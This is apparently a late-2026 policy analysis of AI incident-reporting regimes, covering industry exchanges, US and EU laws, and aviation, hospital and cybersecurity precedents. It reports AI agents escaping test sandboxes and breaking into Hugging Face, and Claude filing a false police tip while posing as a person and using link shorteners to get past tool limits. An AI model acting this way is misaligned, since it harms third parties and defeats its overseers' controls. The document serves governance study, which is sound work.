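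The alliance is counting on companies to report anyway, because security teams already share intelligence about threats. Julien Soriano, a senior security executive at Nvidia, told Axios that there had been "very little pushback", but he said this in the proposal's first days, before any company had to file anything. Threat intelligence is also an imperfect precedent, because it usually describes what an outside attacker did to the contributor. Many SAFE reports would describe what the contributor's own agent did to somebody else.

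SAFE's independence is also unsettled. It is modeled on NASA's confidential reporting system for aviation, but NASA neither runs airlines nor punishes pilots. SAFE's reports would go to a body that the alliance's members are designing, and several of those members sell security products for agents. A finding that every deployer needs better identity controls could be right and also increase those members' sales. The draft's commitment to neutral governance addresses the problem in principle, but SAFE will need rules on who appoints the reviewers and when a reviewer must step aside.

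In CircleID's *Safe for Whom?*, former United Nations official Gabriel Accascina supports the exchange but notes that the document gives no role to any international public institution. The people who run SAFE will decide what counts as an incident and which evidence matters, and those choices will be hard to change after a pilot. Accascina compares this to the internet's system of names and addresses, where private coordination began in the late 1990s and arguments over its legitimacy lasted until 2016. Accascina proposes only that public bodies help define categories of incident and distribute lessons, without a veto or access to confidential reports.

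Accascina also wants a default rule that reports stay confidential and lessons become public, with narrow, reviewable exceptions. This is the more urgent of the two suggestions. The draft allows publication "where appropriate", which could let lessons be withheld on security grounds when they would only embarrass a contributor. A deployer outside the alliance needs the guidance as much as a member does, and may never see the reports behind it.

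The most obvious gap is in the membership. *NVIDIA's Open Security AI Alliance Is Missing Some Big Names* (Muncaster, 2026) notes that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google had not joined when the alliance launched, and they were still absent when it published the draft a week later. The alliance's position may be part of the reason. It campaigns for open models as the foundation of secure AI, and Red Hat contrasted the proprietary models behind the July attack with the open ones that helped to resolve it. A company whose best models are closed might hesitate to report its failures to a group that cites such failures as an argument against closed models.

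Two Forum members, Amazon and Microsoft, do take part in the alliance. They could share general lessons between the two groups, though the Forum's confidentiality and use restrictions presumably stop them from passing on a rival's report. Without the three absentees, SAFE could still do useful work on harnesses, credentials and monitoring, but it would struggle with failures that begin in the models themselves, which the closed exchange was built to handle.

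SAFE has made little visible progress since August. The alliance's website still listed it as a current request for comments in early September, and public reporting through early December mentions no revised text, launch date or first submission. Published criticism has mostly been about legitimacy and incentives. Justin Flores, a reader of Accascina's article, argued that air traffic controllers can see a plane stray whether or not the pilot reports it, while the public learned of the AI escapes only when companies chose to disclose them. Accascina replied that SAFE would at least offer a common record where none exists. That is a fair reason to start, but the record's usefulness would still depend on what companies chose to report.

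### The government's plan for an AI-ISAC

The US government has its own plan for an exchange that would include companies that use AI. It already had a voluntary reporting procedure, set out in the *AI Cybersecurity Collaboration Playbook*, which the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) published in January 2025. CISA is the civilian agency that helps protect essential services from attack. The playbook lists the details a company should include when reporting an AI-related incident or vulnerability, and explains how CISA may analyse and pass on the information. It did not create a new membership body.

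The Trump administration went further in its AI Action Plan of July 2025, which called for an ISAC for AI (AI-ISAC). The Department of Homeland Security, CISA's parent agency, would establish it with CAISI and the White House's cyber office, Cybersecurity Dive reported. It would share intelligence about AI security threats among operators of critical infrastructure. Its focus differs from SAFE's. An AI-ISAC would warn a hospital that criminals were using a new AI tool to attack hospitals, but the plan does not clearly cover a case in which a hospital's own AI agent misused a password with no attacker involved.

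In February 2026 an internal memo on the AI-ISAC was still awaiting a decision. Nick Andersen, a senior CISA official, said the government wanted to avoid duplicating what private groups already did, according to Nextgov/FCW's *AI info-sharing center is in development, CISA official says* (2026). OODA Loop's *AI cybersecurity sharing hub under review as policy talks continue* noted that officials had given no timetable. No launch had become public by early December.

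Meanwhile the government has opened other channels. In July the White House announced a group in which AI developers and providers of essential services would share information about software vulnerabilities (Claims Journal, *US Launching AI and Cybersecurity Coordination Group, White House Says*, 2026). In October CISA and two other agencies published voluntary practices for developers, with routes for reporting incidents and near misses. In November the White House's new AI task force discussed how to encourage banks, energy companies and emergency services to report AI-powered attacks (EconoTimes, *AI Task Force Weighs Reporting*, 2026).

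CISA, which was leading the talks on the AI-ISAC, is not on that task force. Experts told Geller (2026, *As the White House touts its AI task force*) that its absence could hamper work with infrastructure operators. A deployer may now have too many official bodies to report to and still no single place that compares its report with others.

A government exchange would not necessarily solve the legal problem that SAFE leaves open either. When the Department of Homeland Security set up a new forum for discussing threats with industry in 2026, it left out the liability protections that the previous one offered. In Health-ISAC's *DHS Revives Critical Infrastructure Threat Sharing, Without the Legal Shield Industry Wants*, the centre's security chief, Errol Weiss, objects to the omission and wants the government to address the legal exposure.

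The IT-ISAC, the sharing centre for the information technology industry, disputes the need for a new body. Its *Leverage Existing ISACs to Share AI Threat Information* welcomes the Action Plan's recognition that sharing matters, but urges the government to work through existing centres. The IT-ISAC would gain from that choice, but the practical case for it is strong, because banks and hospitals already have sector centres with staff they know and rules they have agreed to.

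AI failures, however, cross sectors. The insurer, the bank and the hospital group in the example might report to different centres, and each centre would see one odd login and miss the pattern. Existing centres could handle this if they recorded AI incidents in the same format and one body compared the records. An AI-ISAC or SAFE could only compare the records, without asking every deployer to join, but the centres would first have to agree on what their members' reports may be used for outside the sector.

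## The case for reporting to authorities and the public

Companies choose whether to join the Frontier Model Forum's exchange or SAFE, and they can leave either one. Supporters of a third approach think no membership rule can fix this weakness. A company has the most reason to keep quiet about the failures that others most need to hear about, because those failures bring lawsuits, regulatory scrutiny and lost customers. These supporters want the law to require reports of serious events, and they want independent investigations and a public record of what went wrong.

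The Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, described in 2024 how a government could use such reports. The government could see how AI causes harm in practice and correct its rules. It could coordinate the response to a major incident, then look for root causes that matter in other sectors. It could also spot early signs of larger harms. A private exchange might spot those signs too, but it can't change regulations.

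Supporters also complain that outsiders cannot tell whether a voluntary exchange works. The Future of Life Institute's *Serious Incident Reporting Government Notifications* (2025) describes the Forum's agreement and adds that "details on implementation and use are unclear". The Forum's two later updates did little to address this complaint.

Events in the summer of 2026 offer some evidence that public disclosure spreads lessons between rivals. OpenAI's announcement of 21 July prompted Anthropic to review its own security tests, according to Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations*. Nine days later Anthropic disclosed the three break-ins it had found and encouraged other developers to run similar reviews. A private warning through the Forum, to which both companies belong, could have had the same effect on Anthropic, but it would not have reached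 developers outside the Forum's six members.

That review, in which Anthropic used AI agents to search roughly 141,000 transcripts, missed a set in which Claude had internet access, according to the company's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026). Staff found the missing set in August while assembling transcripts for METR, the non-profit that had also examined OpenAI's agents. It contained a fourth break-in, from January. Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts and found nothing else as serious.

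The prospect of outside review therefore exposed a gap before METR had reported anything. This is one case, and Anthropic might have found the transcripts anyway. The case also shows a company disclosing a good deal without a legal order. Supporters of compulsory reporting can answer that the chain of events began with OpenAI's announcement, which came five days after the victim had gone public.

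### What the laws now require

California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, took effect in January 2026. New York's RAISE Act, which the governor signed in December 2025 and the legislature later amended, takes effect in January 2027. The European Union's AI Act has separate rules for the most capable general-purpose models and for "high-risk" systems, such as software that screens job applicants.

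| | California, SB 53 | New York, RAISE Act | EU, most capable general-purpose models | EU, high-risk systems |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who reports | Developers of frontier models | Developers of frontier models | Developers | Suppliers of the system; deployers must alert the supplier and the authority |
| Trigger | A "critical safety incident" | Close to California's | A "serious incident" | A "serious incident" |
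| Deadline | 15 days from discovery; 24 hours if death or serious injury is imminent | 72 hours | "Without undue delay"; 2 to 15 days under a code of practice | 15 days at most; 10 for a death, 2 for critical infrastructure |
| Who sees the report | Office of Emergency Services | A new office in the Department of Financial Services | The European Commission's AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities | National market regulators |
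| Must lessons reach other developers? | No, but the state will publish an anonymised annual summary | No, but the office will publish an annual report | No | No |

The trigger does most to determine what an authority learns. SB 53 applies to models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations, and it recognises four kinds of critical safety incident:

- Someone gains unauthorised access to a model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model), or alters or steals them, and death or injury results.
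- A catastrophic risk comes about. Roughly, this means that a model contributes to a single event that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or does more than $1 billion in damage.
- The developer loses control of a model, and death or injury results.
- A model deceives its developer to get round controls, outside a test designed to provoke such behaviour, and in a way that shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe.

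Only the fourth can apply when nobody has been hurt and no disaster has happened, so the law doesn't cover most near misses. A separate provision requires the largest developers to send the state regular summaries of how they assess catastrophic risks from their own internal use of models, but those summaries describe expected risks rather than what an agent actually did.

The EU definition of a serious incident is broader, covering death and serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, breaches of laws that protect fundamental rights, and serious harm to property or the environment. The code of practice, which developers may sign to show that they comply with the rules for general-purpose models, adds a five-day deadline for serious cybersecurity breaches. Under the code, a developer files a short first report, updates it while the incident continues,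 and completes a final report within 60 days of resolving it.

Deployers have a reporting duty only under the high-risk rules, which do not apply yet. A July 2026 amendment postponed the high-risk duties to December 2027 for some systems and August 2028 for others, according to *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (National Law Review, 2026). Until then, none of these four regimes requires a bank to tell anyone when its AI agent goes wrong.

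In every case the information goes to an authority, with little provision for sharing it back with developers. California exempts incident reports from its public-records law and will publish only anonymised totals and summaries, starting in 2027. An engineer at a rival developer could wait a year to learn of an incident and still not know what kind it was or where it occurred.

### How officials treated the Hugging Face incident

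California officials said the break-in did not meet the state's threshold for mandatory reporting, according to *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, a September 2026 policy brief by Zaheed Kara for GovAI, an AI governance research organisation.

The wording of SB 53 makes that answer unsurprising. Nobody has reported a death or injury, or damage anywhere near $1 billion. The deception clause comes closest to applying, since the agents bypassed OpenAI's controls. But an agent can escape a sandbox without deceiving anyone, and the event would also have to show a materially higher risk of catastrophe. The point could be argued either way, and a company will usually prefer the reading that requires no report. California's attorney general later sued OpenAI over the incident, but a lawsuit is a slow and hostile way to obtain facts.

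OpenAI notified the EU authorities. But as GovAI points out, EU rules don't require an independent investigation of an incident or require developers to routinely share the lessons across the industry. European regulators could therefore know about the escape without telling other developers whose sandboxes have the same weakness.

In Britain, it was unclear which rules, if any, applied. Chi Onwurah, who chairs the Science, Innovation and Technology Committee, wrote to the minister for AI on 4 September to ask what reporting requirements covered such incidents and whether voluntary commitments from developers were still enough (House of Commons, *AI safety and ARIA governance*, 2026).

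GovAI says the public has heard of recent incidents only through independent research and disclosures by AI companies, their victims and government evaluators, even though several jurisdictions already have reporting laws. This is good evidence that the laws don't inform the public, but weaker evidence that they don't inform governments, since the reports are confidential and an authority may hold some that nobody else knows about. Even if it does, other developers can't learn from those reports because they won't see them.

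### Claude's unintended actions on real websites

On 9 October Anthropic disclosed a batch of lesser failures, which came from its evaluations and from its own internal use of Claude. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) sorts them into four categories:

- Claude exploited a basic software flaw to run commands on a server.
- It submitted a sensitive form on a real website when it should not have.
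- It worked around a restriction to reach data that required a token or a fee.
- It used link-shortening services to get past limits in the tool it uses to fetch web pages.

Some of the websites belonged to federal, state or local government agencies. Anthropic briefed the White House, notified each agency and suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations. It said the cases had minimal impact and were much less severe than the earlier break-ins.

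The best-known case involved the sensitive form. Anthropic had asked Claude Haiku 4.5, one of its smaller models, to invent and carry out example tasks on randomly selected web pages. Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reported that on 18 July the model sent a false tip to a Philadelphia police website about unsolved murders. According to Landymore's *Police Furious After an Anthropic AI Model Submitted a Bogus Tip* (2026), the model posed as a person who might have information about the case. The tip was marked as spam, so it seems to have wasted little or no police time.

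Anthropic told the police on 7 October, according to CBS News' *Philadelphia police says its unsolved murder website received "false homicide tip"* (2026). That was 81 days after the event. The police called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting it "unacceptable".

None of the four legal regimes would clearly have required a report, because a false tip that goes to spam doesn't injure anyone or disrupt anything. A legal deadline wouldn't have helped much either, since most of the delay came before Anthropic noticed the tip, and a deadline like California's starts only at discovery. That rule is fair to a company that could not have known. But a company that rarely checks its logs will discover less and have fewer reports to file, so a reporting duty needs to be paired with some duty to check.

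The disclosure is still useful to other developers. Anyone who runs an agent with a restricted browsing tool can now test whether it uses link shorteners to escape the restriction. But Anthropic withheld the organisations' names and some details of each case, partly because the organisations asked it to and partly to avoid exposing weaknesses in their systems. Public reports will often have similar omissions. An authority that received the full version in confidence could check whether the omissions were justified.

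### Seven changes to the reporting rules

GovAI's brief proposes seven changes to the American state laws and the EU rules. The cases of 2026 show what each might have done.

1. *Make reports of near misses mandatory.* OpenAI's agents gave warning signs in May and June, before they had harmed another company.
2. *Cover incidents during training, evaluation and internal use.* OpenAI's and Anthropic's agents both did their damage at this stage.
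3. *Require independent investigation of sufficiently serious incidents and near misses.* METR saw OpenAI's records by invitation, and OpenAI set the dates it could examine.
4. *Require more reliable ways to trace an agent to the company running it.* Hugging Face had a log of the attack for days without knowing whose agents had carried it out.
5. *Specify what data developers must keep.* An investigator can't examine a transcript that the company deleted after 30 days.
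6. *Try out safe harbours for candid, early reports.* A company may otherwise fear that its own report will become evidence against it.
7. *Make developers plan repairs, check that they carry them out, and see that lessons reach the rest of the industry.* None of the present regimes guarantees the last step.

The second change would have seemed less pressing a year or two earlier. *A proposal for an incident regime that tracks and counters threats* (2025) called for a compulsory system because frontier AI is, it argued, "security-critical", like civilian nuclear power, aviation and the riskiest life-sciences research. The proposed system was for incidents after deployment, so it would have left out the Hugging Face break-in.

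GovAI's third and seventh changes would probably do the most for shared learning, because they concern what happens after a report arrives. They would also be the hardest to carry out. An independent investigator needs people who can read thousands of agent transcripts, and most people with that skill work for the companies under investigation or for a few small non-profits. Under the first change, large developers could generate thousands of reports a day if every blocked login counts as a near miss. The value of the reporting duty would therefore depend on how "near miss" is defined, which the summary of the brief does not specify.

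### Using California's law as a test

*Trust but Verify* (2026), a Carnegie Endowment for International Peace report on SB 53 by a group led by Scott Singer, describes a more patient approach. It starts from what it calls an evidence dilemma. AI changes so quickly that a government that acts early may lock in bad rules, while one that waits may leave people exposed to serious harm. SB 53 responds by letting companies design their own safety practices, provided they disclose the evidence behind them and public bodies can check it.

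On this view, incident reports can test a company's claims. If a developer says its sandbox is secure and then reports three escapes, the state learns about both the sandbox and the developer's judgement. The Carnegie report acknowledges that California still has to make sure it receives enough information on serious incidents and decide how to sort it. It predicts that the early choices will shape how the state handles risks for years.

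Carnegie and GovAI differ mainly in emphasis. GovAI wants legislators to rewrite the reporting triggers, while Carnegie first wants to implement SB 53 well and learn from it. But the existing law's narrow trigger limits how much evidence it can generate. If companies report only two or three events in a year, the state won't know whether AI was safe that year or whether failures fell below the reporting threshold.

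This field is small, and several contributors to the Carnegie report have since changed jobs within it. Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar is now at Anthropic, and Michael Chen has joined the California office that receives the incident reports.

### Proposals in Westminster and Washington

Britain has no law specifically on the safety of frontier AI. It relies on the AI Security Institute, a government body that tests models with their developers' consent. In *Guardrails for growth*, published on 18 November 2026, MPs on the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee praise the institute but stress that it isn't a regulator. They say voluntary cooperation doesn't guarantee that companies will disclose incidents, give access to new models before release, or act when the institute's safety assessment differs from their own.

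The lack of mandatory incident reporting is one of ten gaps the committee lists in Britain's arrangements. Some of the other gaps could make reporting less effective. Britain has no power to restrict or halt a model's deployment, so an authority that received an alarming report might be unable to do more than reply. Whistleblowers also have too little protection, and an employee may be the only person able to reveal that a company failed to report an incident. The committee also proposes a statutory duty on developers to prevent harm.

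Former OpenAI and Anthropic staff helped open the parliamentary inquiry into AI security risks. According to UK Parliament's *House of Commons Committee opens major new inquiry into AI security risks* (2026), they told MPs in October that they had left over safety concerns, and MPs then put their evidence to representatives of OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google DeepMind. Sharing safety data only among companies gives former staff no comparable chance to contradict a company in public.

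The committee also admits that most of the leading models come from companies based in the United States and China, beyond Britain's jurisdiction. Britain could still make reporting a condition of doing business there, but this would be harder to enforce if a model escaped from a test in California and never touched a British system.

In the United States, Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan introduced a federal bill on 23 July, two days after OpenAI admitted responsibility for the Hugging Face attack. According to *Congress moves at tech pace*, the Frontier Risk Oversight, National Transparency, Independent Evaluation, and Reporting Act, or FRONTIER Act, has four more sponsors from both parties. The bill's text came largely from a 269-page draft that was already in circulation, so the attack had less to do with the timing than the dates suggest.

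Senator Mark Warner has favoured a voluntary federal system. The Secure AI Act, which he introduced with Senator Thom Tillis in May 2024, would have created a public database for voluntary reports of AI safety and security incidents. It would also have had federal agencies adapt the national catalogues of software vulnerabilities to cover flaws in AI. The bill lapsed at the end of that Congress. A voluntary database would give rivals and researchers a common record without a legal fight over reporting thresholds, but companies would still decide what to report. It would therefore address the secrecy of the state systems more than companies' failure to report.

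### What outsiders can report

Besides companies and governments, reports can come from users who notice odd behaviour and independent researchers who look for it. The 2025 proposal by Longpre and colleagues would send each report of a flaw to every affected company. It also covers a researcher's earlier decision about whether to report at all. Its standard form would let a recipient identify the system and reproduce the problem. Under the proposal, developers would accept reports about more than conventional security bugs and promise not to sue or ban researchers who follow agreed rules.

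The scheme collects reports of flaws, including those that have not yet hurt anyone. A researcher who finds that a chatbot can be prompted to reveal private data could report it before a criminal tried the same thing. A successor project, FLARE-AI, followed in 2026. Any channel of this kind is limited because outsiders can test only what they can reach. No independent researcher, for example, could have found the message board that OpenAI's agents built inside a private test network.

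Public databases, by contrast, start with harm that has already come to light. The AI Incident Database grew out of work its founder, Sean McGregor, began about eight years ago with the Partnership on AI, a non-profit coalition. It collects public accounts of harm and groups those about the same event. The Guardian used the database's analysis to report that fraud with deepfakes (convincing fake images, audio or video) had reached an "industrial scale", and the OECD drew on the database's work for a common reporting framework. The OECD also runs its own monitor, which uses software to pick out incidents and hazards from news articles.

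These records are useful for showing that a kind of harm is spreading, but much less useful to engineers, because newspaper stories about deepfake scams seldom include which model the criminals used or which safeguard failed. The records also omit events that no journalist hears about. The false tip in Philadelphia left no visible victim, and it might never have entered a database if Anthropic had not notified the police.

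McGregor now thinks the effort is probably at an impasse, and proposes integrating companies' legal and engineering departments better. Coming from someone who spent years building a public alternative to company disclosure, this suggests that outside collection can't replace what companies know. A company's engineers understand the failure, but its lawyers usually have a say in whether anyone else hears of it.

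### Whether a duty to report would discourage sharing

The Frontier Model Forum objects to broad reporting duties on the grounds that sharing depends on trust. It argues that sharing quickly loses its value if participants fear penalties, lawsuits or a competitive disadvantage.

Suppose an engineer at one developer sees an agent probing the limits of its sandbox in an unfamiliar way. Under a purely voluntary arrangement, the engineer could warn counterparts at five rivals that afternoon. If the behavior might be a reportable incident, the company's lawyers will want to determine whether it is before any warning goes out. The warning may then go out a week later without the useful details, or not at all.

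The Forum also has practical complaints. Vague definitions lead companies to interpret the duty differently, so an authority can't compare their reports. A deadline that assumes the company already knows the cause will produce unreliable explanations. And an authority may lack the staff to act on the reports it receives.

OpenAI's experience supports the complaint about deadlines. Its first public explanation, on 21 July, of why the agents acted as they did needed correction a month later. But the EU code's sequence of a first report, updates and a final report largely deals with this problem, because a company can report the facts it has and explain the cause later.

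The claim that reporting duties discourage sharing is harder to assess, because it is a prediction about how companies will behave and the Forum's brief gives no example of a developer that withheld information. SB 53 had been in force for four months when the Forum reported in May that its exchange was producing safety improvements. A narrow duty evidently hasn't shut the exchange down, but this is little evidence of how a broad duty would affect it.

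A duty to report to authorities discourages companies from sharing with rivals most when joining an exchange creates an obligation that a company outside would escape. If the law attaches the duty to the event itself, a company cannot avoid reporting by keeping the event from its rivals. Even this duty would discourage some sharing, because a message to rivals is also proof that the company knew about the event on a certain date, and a prosecutor could use it to show that the official report was late.

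Several writers have proposed combining mandatory and voluntary reporting. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, would add "citizen reporting" by the public, journalists and watchdog groups, and would send all three kinds of report to an independent outside body. Before the state laws passed, CSET surveyed the field and found only two organisations actively collecting reports from citizens. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI*, by Kevin Wei and Lennart Heim, draws on nine other industries and considers both legal thresholds and voluntary channels. Wei and Heim count events that could have caused harm as incidents, along with those that did.

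In a hybrid system, the law typically requires reports of grave harm, and voluntary channels handle smaller failures and early warnings. The Forum could accept most of that. Its main objection is to GovAI's demand that reports of near misses also be compulsory.

Legislators could narrow the dispute by listing a few near misses that staff can recognise without judging how dangerous they were. The list could include an agent reaching the open internet from a supposedly sealed test, or using a password nobody issued to it. OpenAI would then have had to report the escape of 26 May but not the failed attempt of 8 May, which it could still have shared with rivals through a voluntary channel. Agents will also fail in ways nobody anticipated, so an authority would have to revise the list about as often as developers release new models.

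## Whether companies report candidly without legal protection

A law that makes companies file reports can't easily make them candid. Engineers who know why an agent escaped its sandbox have some choice about what they write down, and a company will choose its words carefully if it expects them to be used in court. Supporters of safe harbours conclude that companies need legal protection before they will report candidly. Critics think protection would mainly help careless companies avoid paying for the harm they do. Aviation, health care and cybersecurity have each tried a different form of protection.

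### Six firms with one report each

Suppose six developers each have a report on one of their own failures. Each report is worth 3 to every rival that reads it, because the rival can fix the same weakness before it causes trouble. The owner loses 5 by sharing it, through legal risk, embarrassment and lost advantage. These numbers are invented, but the reasoning holds for many other values.

If all six firms share, each receives five reports worth 15 in total and loses 5 by sharing its own, so it gains 10. A firm that withholds its report while the other five share gains the full 15. Withholding leaves a firm better off by 5 whatever the others do, so a firm that considers only its own gain will withhold. If all six reason this way, each gains nothing instead of the 10 it would have gained if all had shared.

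An exchange can change the best choice by changing its rules. The table gives one firm's gain when the other five share.

| Rule | Gain if it shares | Gain if it withholds | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| No special rule | 10 | 15 | Withhold |
| Legal protection cuts the cost of sharing to 1 | 14 | 15 | Withhold, by a small margin |
| The cost is 1 and contributors also get a personal benefit worth 2 | 16 | 15 | Share |
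| The cost is 5 and non-contributors receive nothing | 10 | 0 | Share |

Legal protection alone does not lead a purely selfish firm to report, because reporting still leaves it slightly worse off. But protection reduces the incentive to stay silent from 5 to 1, and an engineer's conscience or the hope of a favour in return might be enough to overcome what remains.

Excluding non-contributors works better in theory, but such an exchange is hard to start. A firm that joins one other contributor receives 3 and loses 5 by reporting, for a net loss of 2. With two others, it receives 6 and has a net gain of 1. The exchange therefore needs three committed members before joining makes sense for any of them. If legal protection cuts the loss from reporting to 2, two members are enough.

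Exclusion also works only if the exchange can tell who is withholding reports. A member could submit something harmless, keep its access and withhold the report that it would lose 5 by sharing. Repeated dealings help a little, because a firm that the others catch and shut out of the next round loses the 10 it would have made. But withholding avoids a loss of 5, so the threat deters a firm only if the chance of being caught is above 50%.

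Economists studied more elaborate versions of this problem when the first ISACs appeared. *Sharing information on computer systems security* (Lawrence Gordon, Martin Loeb and William Lucyshyn, 2003) models firms that choose how much to spend on security and benefit from what others have learned. Sharing lets each firm reach a given level of security for less money. Each firm then spends less, so overall security can rise or fall depending on how much the shared information helps. Without an added incentive, each firm also tries to free-ride by breaking its promise to share. An AI developer might similarly cut its own testing if it received a steady supply of jailbreaks found by rivals.

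Esther Gal-Or and Anindya Ghose (2005) added price competition in *The Economic Incentives for Sharing Security Information*. In their model, better security attracts customers, and sharing and investment in security are "strategic complements", meaning that more of one encourages more of the other. Sharing is worth more to larger firms. It is also worth more when the firms' products are closer substitutes, which is surprising because close competitors seem to have the most to lose from helping each other.

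Leading AI models are fairly close substitutes, so the model in the 2005 paper implies that their developers should gain a good deal from sharing. That prediction depends on customers rewarding safety. If a published failure makes customers wary of every AI company, rivals have a common interest in preventing the next one, but if customers leave for a competitor, the company that failed has a stronger reason to keep quiet. Both papers are mathematical arguments about security spending, and neither measured how companies behave when they have to report on themselves.

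### Why pilots report to NASA

On 1 December 1974, a TWA airliner approaching Washington's Dulles airport descended too early and hit a mountain, killing all 92 people on board. Six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had misread the approach in the same way and narrowly missed the ground. United had warned its own pilots, but there was no channel for passing the warning to TWA's pilots.

The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) set up a safety reporting programme in 1975. Pilots were reluctant to report their mistakes to the agency that could suspend their licences, so the FAA asked NASA, which understood aircraft and had no power to punish anyone, to receive the reports instead. NASA has run the resulting Aviation Safety Reporting System since 1976. Wei and Heim, in *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI*, call it the "gold standard" for a voluntary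 system not run by a regulator, and attribute much of pilots' trust in it to NASA's separation from enforcement.

Pilots, air traffic controllers, mechanics, dispatchers and cabin crew can all submit reports to NASA. The form asks for a name and contact details, so analysts can telephone the reporter to ask what happened, which would be impossible if reports were anonymous from the start. If analysts find an urgent hazard, they alert the FAA or whoever else can correct it. NASA then returns the identifying section of the form to the reporter, stamped with the date, and keeps no copy. It removes the names of people and organisations from the report, and deletes or generalises dates, times and other details that could reveal them. NASA says it has never breached a reporter's confidentiality.

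The date stamp matters because it can spare the reporter a penalty. The FAA may still find that a pilot broke a rule, but it will not impose a fine or suspend the pilot's licence if all of these conditions hold:

- The violation was inadvertent.
- It did not involve a crime or an accident, or show that the pilot was unqualified or incompetent.
- The FAA has not found the pilot in violation in the previous five years.
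- The pilot can prove that the report went to NASA within ten days of the violation, or of learning about it.

A separate regulation bars the FAA from using the report in enforcement, except for accidents and crimes. NASA passes reports of accidents and crimes to the authorities with the names attached. The FAA can also build a case from radar data or a controller's account, because the rule covers only what the pilot told NASA.

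In the six-firm example, the waiver is the personal benefit that makes sharing the better choice. A pilot who has strayed from an assigned altitude benefits from filing a report that week, whether or not anyone else files. This incentive probably explains much of the system's volume, which has reached about 100,000 reports a year and more than two million since 1976.

The number of reports filed with NASA can't be read as an accident rate, partly because legal protection gives pilots more reason to report mistakes that the FAA might pursue than mistakes that only they noticed. Several people may also describe the same event, NASA doesn't verify most accounts, and a rise in reports may mean only that filing has become easier. Calculating a rate would also require the number of flights without trouble, which the system doesn't record. At best, the number of distinct events of one kind that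 people report is a minimum for how many occurred.

An AI version of NASA's aviation reporting system would have to deal with two differences. American aviation has hundreds of thousands of licensed pilots, so a report without a name or airline is hard to trace, but an anonymous report about AI would be easier to trace because there are only a handful of leading developers. NASA's system also protects individuals, while most proposals for AI would protect companies. A system closer to NASA's would let an engineer report directly to an outside body without asking the company's lawyers. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* notes that the FAA maintains at least eight voluntary programmes for different groups of aviation employees. AI has no comparable programme for the people who read agents' transcripts.

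### Hospitals and the privilege for safety analysis

An injured patient could use a hospital's written account of its own mistake as evidence in a lawsuit. The Patient Safety and Quality Improvement Act of 2005 therefore gives legal privilege to the analysis of an error that a hospital sends to a Patient Safety Organization (PSO), an outside body that compares reports from many hospitals and returns advice. Litigants and regulators generally can't obtain this "patient safety work product" or use it in civil, criminal or administrative proceedings, and anyone who knowingly or recklessly discloses it risks a fine. The exceptions are narrow. For example, a judge may release it in a criminal case after examining it in private and finding that it contains important evidence of a crime that is not reasonably available elsewhere.

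The privilege does not cover medical records, bills or other original documents, or information that exists separately from the safety process. If a nurse gives ten times the intended dose, the patient can still learn about it from the chart, but the patient's lawyer can't get the hospital's later discussion of why the pharmacy's software allowed the order.

In 2019 the inspector general of the Department of Health and Human Services surveyed hospitals for *Patient Safety Organizations: Hospital Participation, Value, and Challenges*. About a decade after the patient safety organization (PSO) programme began, 59% of general acute-care hospitals worked with a PSO. Of those, 97% found the relationship valuable and half found it very valuable. Eight in ten said the PSO's feedback had helped prevent future harm to patients.

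These figures are encouraging, but they come from hospitals judging a service they had chosen, and they don't measure how many injuries the service prevented. The privilege was also not the only reason to participate. Under a rule that took effect in 2017, insurers selling plans on the Affordable Care Act's exchanges could contract with a hospital of more than 50 beds only if it worked with a PSO or had an approved alternative. Even with this rule and a strong privilege, about four in ten hospitals did not take part. Some considered PSOs redundant because they already had other safety programmes.

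Courts have also disagreed about which documents the privilege covers. The hardest cases involve reports that state law requires hospitals to keep. In *Tibbs v. Bunnell* (2014), Kentucky's Supreme Court held that a hospital could not shield such a report by placing it in its PSO system. The court relaxed this rule in *Baptist Health Richmond v. Clouse* (2016) for hospitals that had met their state reporting duties. Florida's constitution gives patients a right to see records of adverse incidents, and in *Charles v. Southern Baptist Hospital* (2017) the state's Supreme Court held that the federal privilege did not override that right. A federal appeals court read the privilege more broadly in *In re BayCare Medical Group* (2024), holding that material could be privileged even if the hospital also used it for other purposes.

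AI developers would face the same problem. Suppose a company has to report an incident to California and also sends an exchange its analysis of the causes. If the two documents overlap, a claimant will argue that the overlapping material is a compulsory record, and the company will argue that it is protected analysis. Legislators could reduce the dispute by requiring a short factual report that is always available to the authorities and protecting a separate discussion of causes. They would still have to decide whether an engineer's first notes belong with the report or the protected discussion. After the hospital cases, a company can't be sure the privilege would cover those notes, and that uncertainty gives its lawyers another reason to advise silence.

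### The 2015 cybersecurity law and its lapses

The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 is the nearest American precedent for protecting companies that share data with their rivals. It covers "cyber threat indicators", such as a malicious web address or a method of attack, and "defensive measures" against them. The Congressional Research Service's *The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015* (2026) lists protection from liability for sharing and exemptions from antitrust law and from federal and state disclosure rules. Sharing under the Act also does not waive legal privilege, and the government's use of the information for regulatory enforcement is limited, according to WilmerHale's *Critical National Security Law, CISA 2015, Set to Expire* (2025).

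Companies receive these protections only if they share for a cybersecurity purpose and remove personal information unrelated to the threat. According to Mayer Brown (2025), the liability protection depends on good-faith compliance, and no company has a duty to share or to act on what it receives.

Congress wrote the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 to last ten years and has since failed to agree on a long renewal. The dates come from the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine's *Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act Expires* (2025), Inside Privacy's *Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 Reauthorized Through September 2026* (2026) and DiMolfetta's *Stopgap funding bill temporarily extends key cyber info-sharing law* (2026).

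| Date | Status of the Act |
|---|---|
| 30 September 2025 | The original term ends and the first lapse begins |
| 12 November 2025 | Congress extends the Act to 30 January 2026 |
| 30 January 2026 | The second lapse begins |
| 3 February 2026 | A new law extends the Act to 30 September 2026 |
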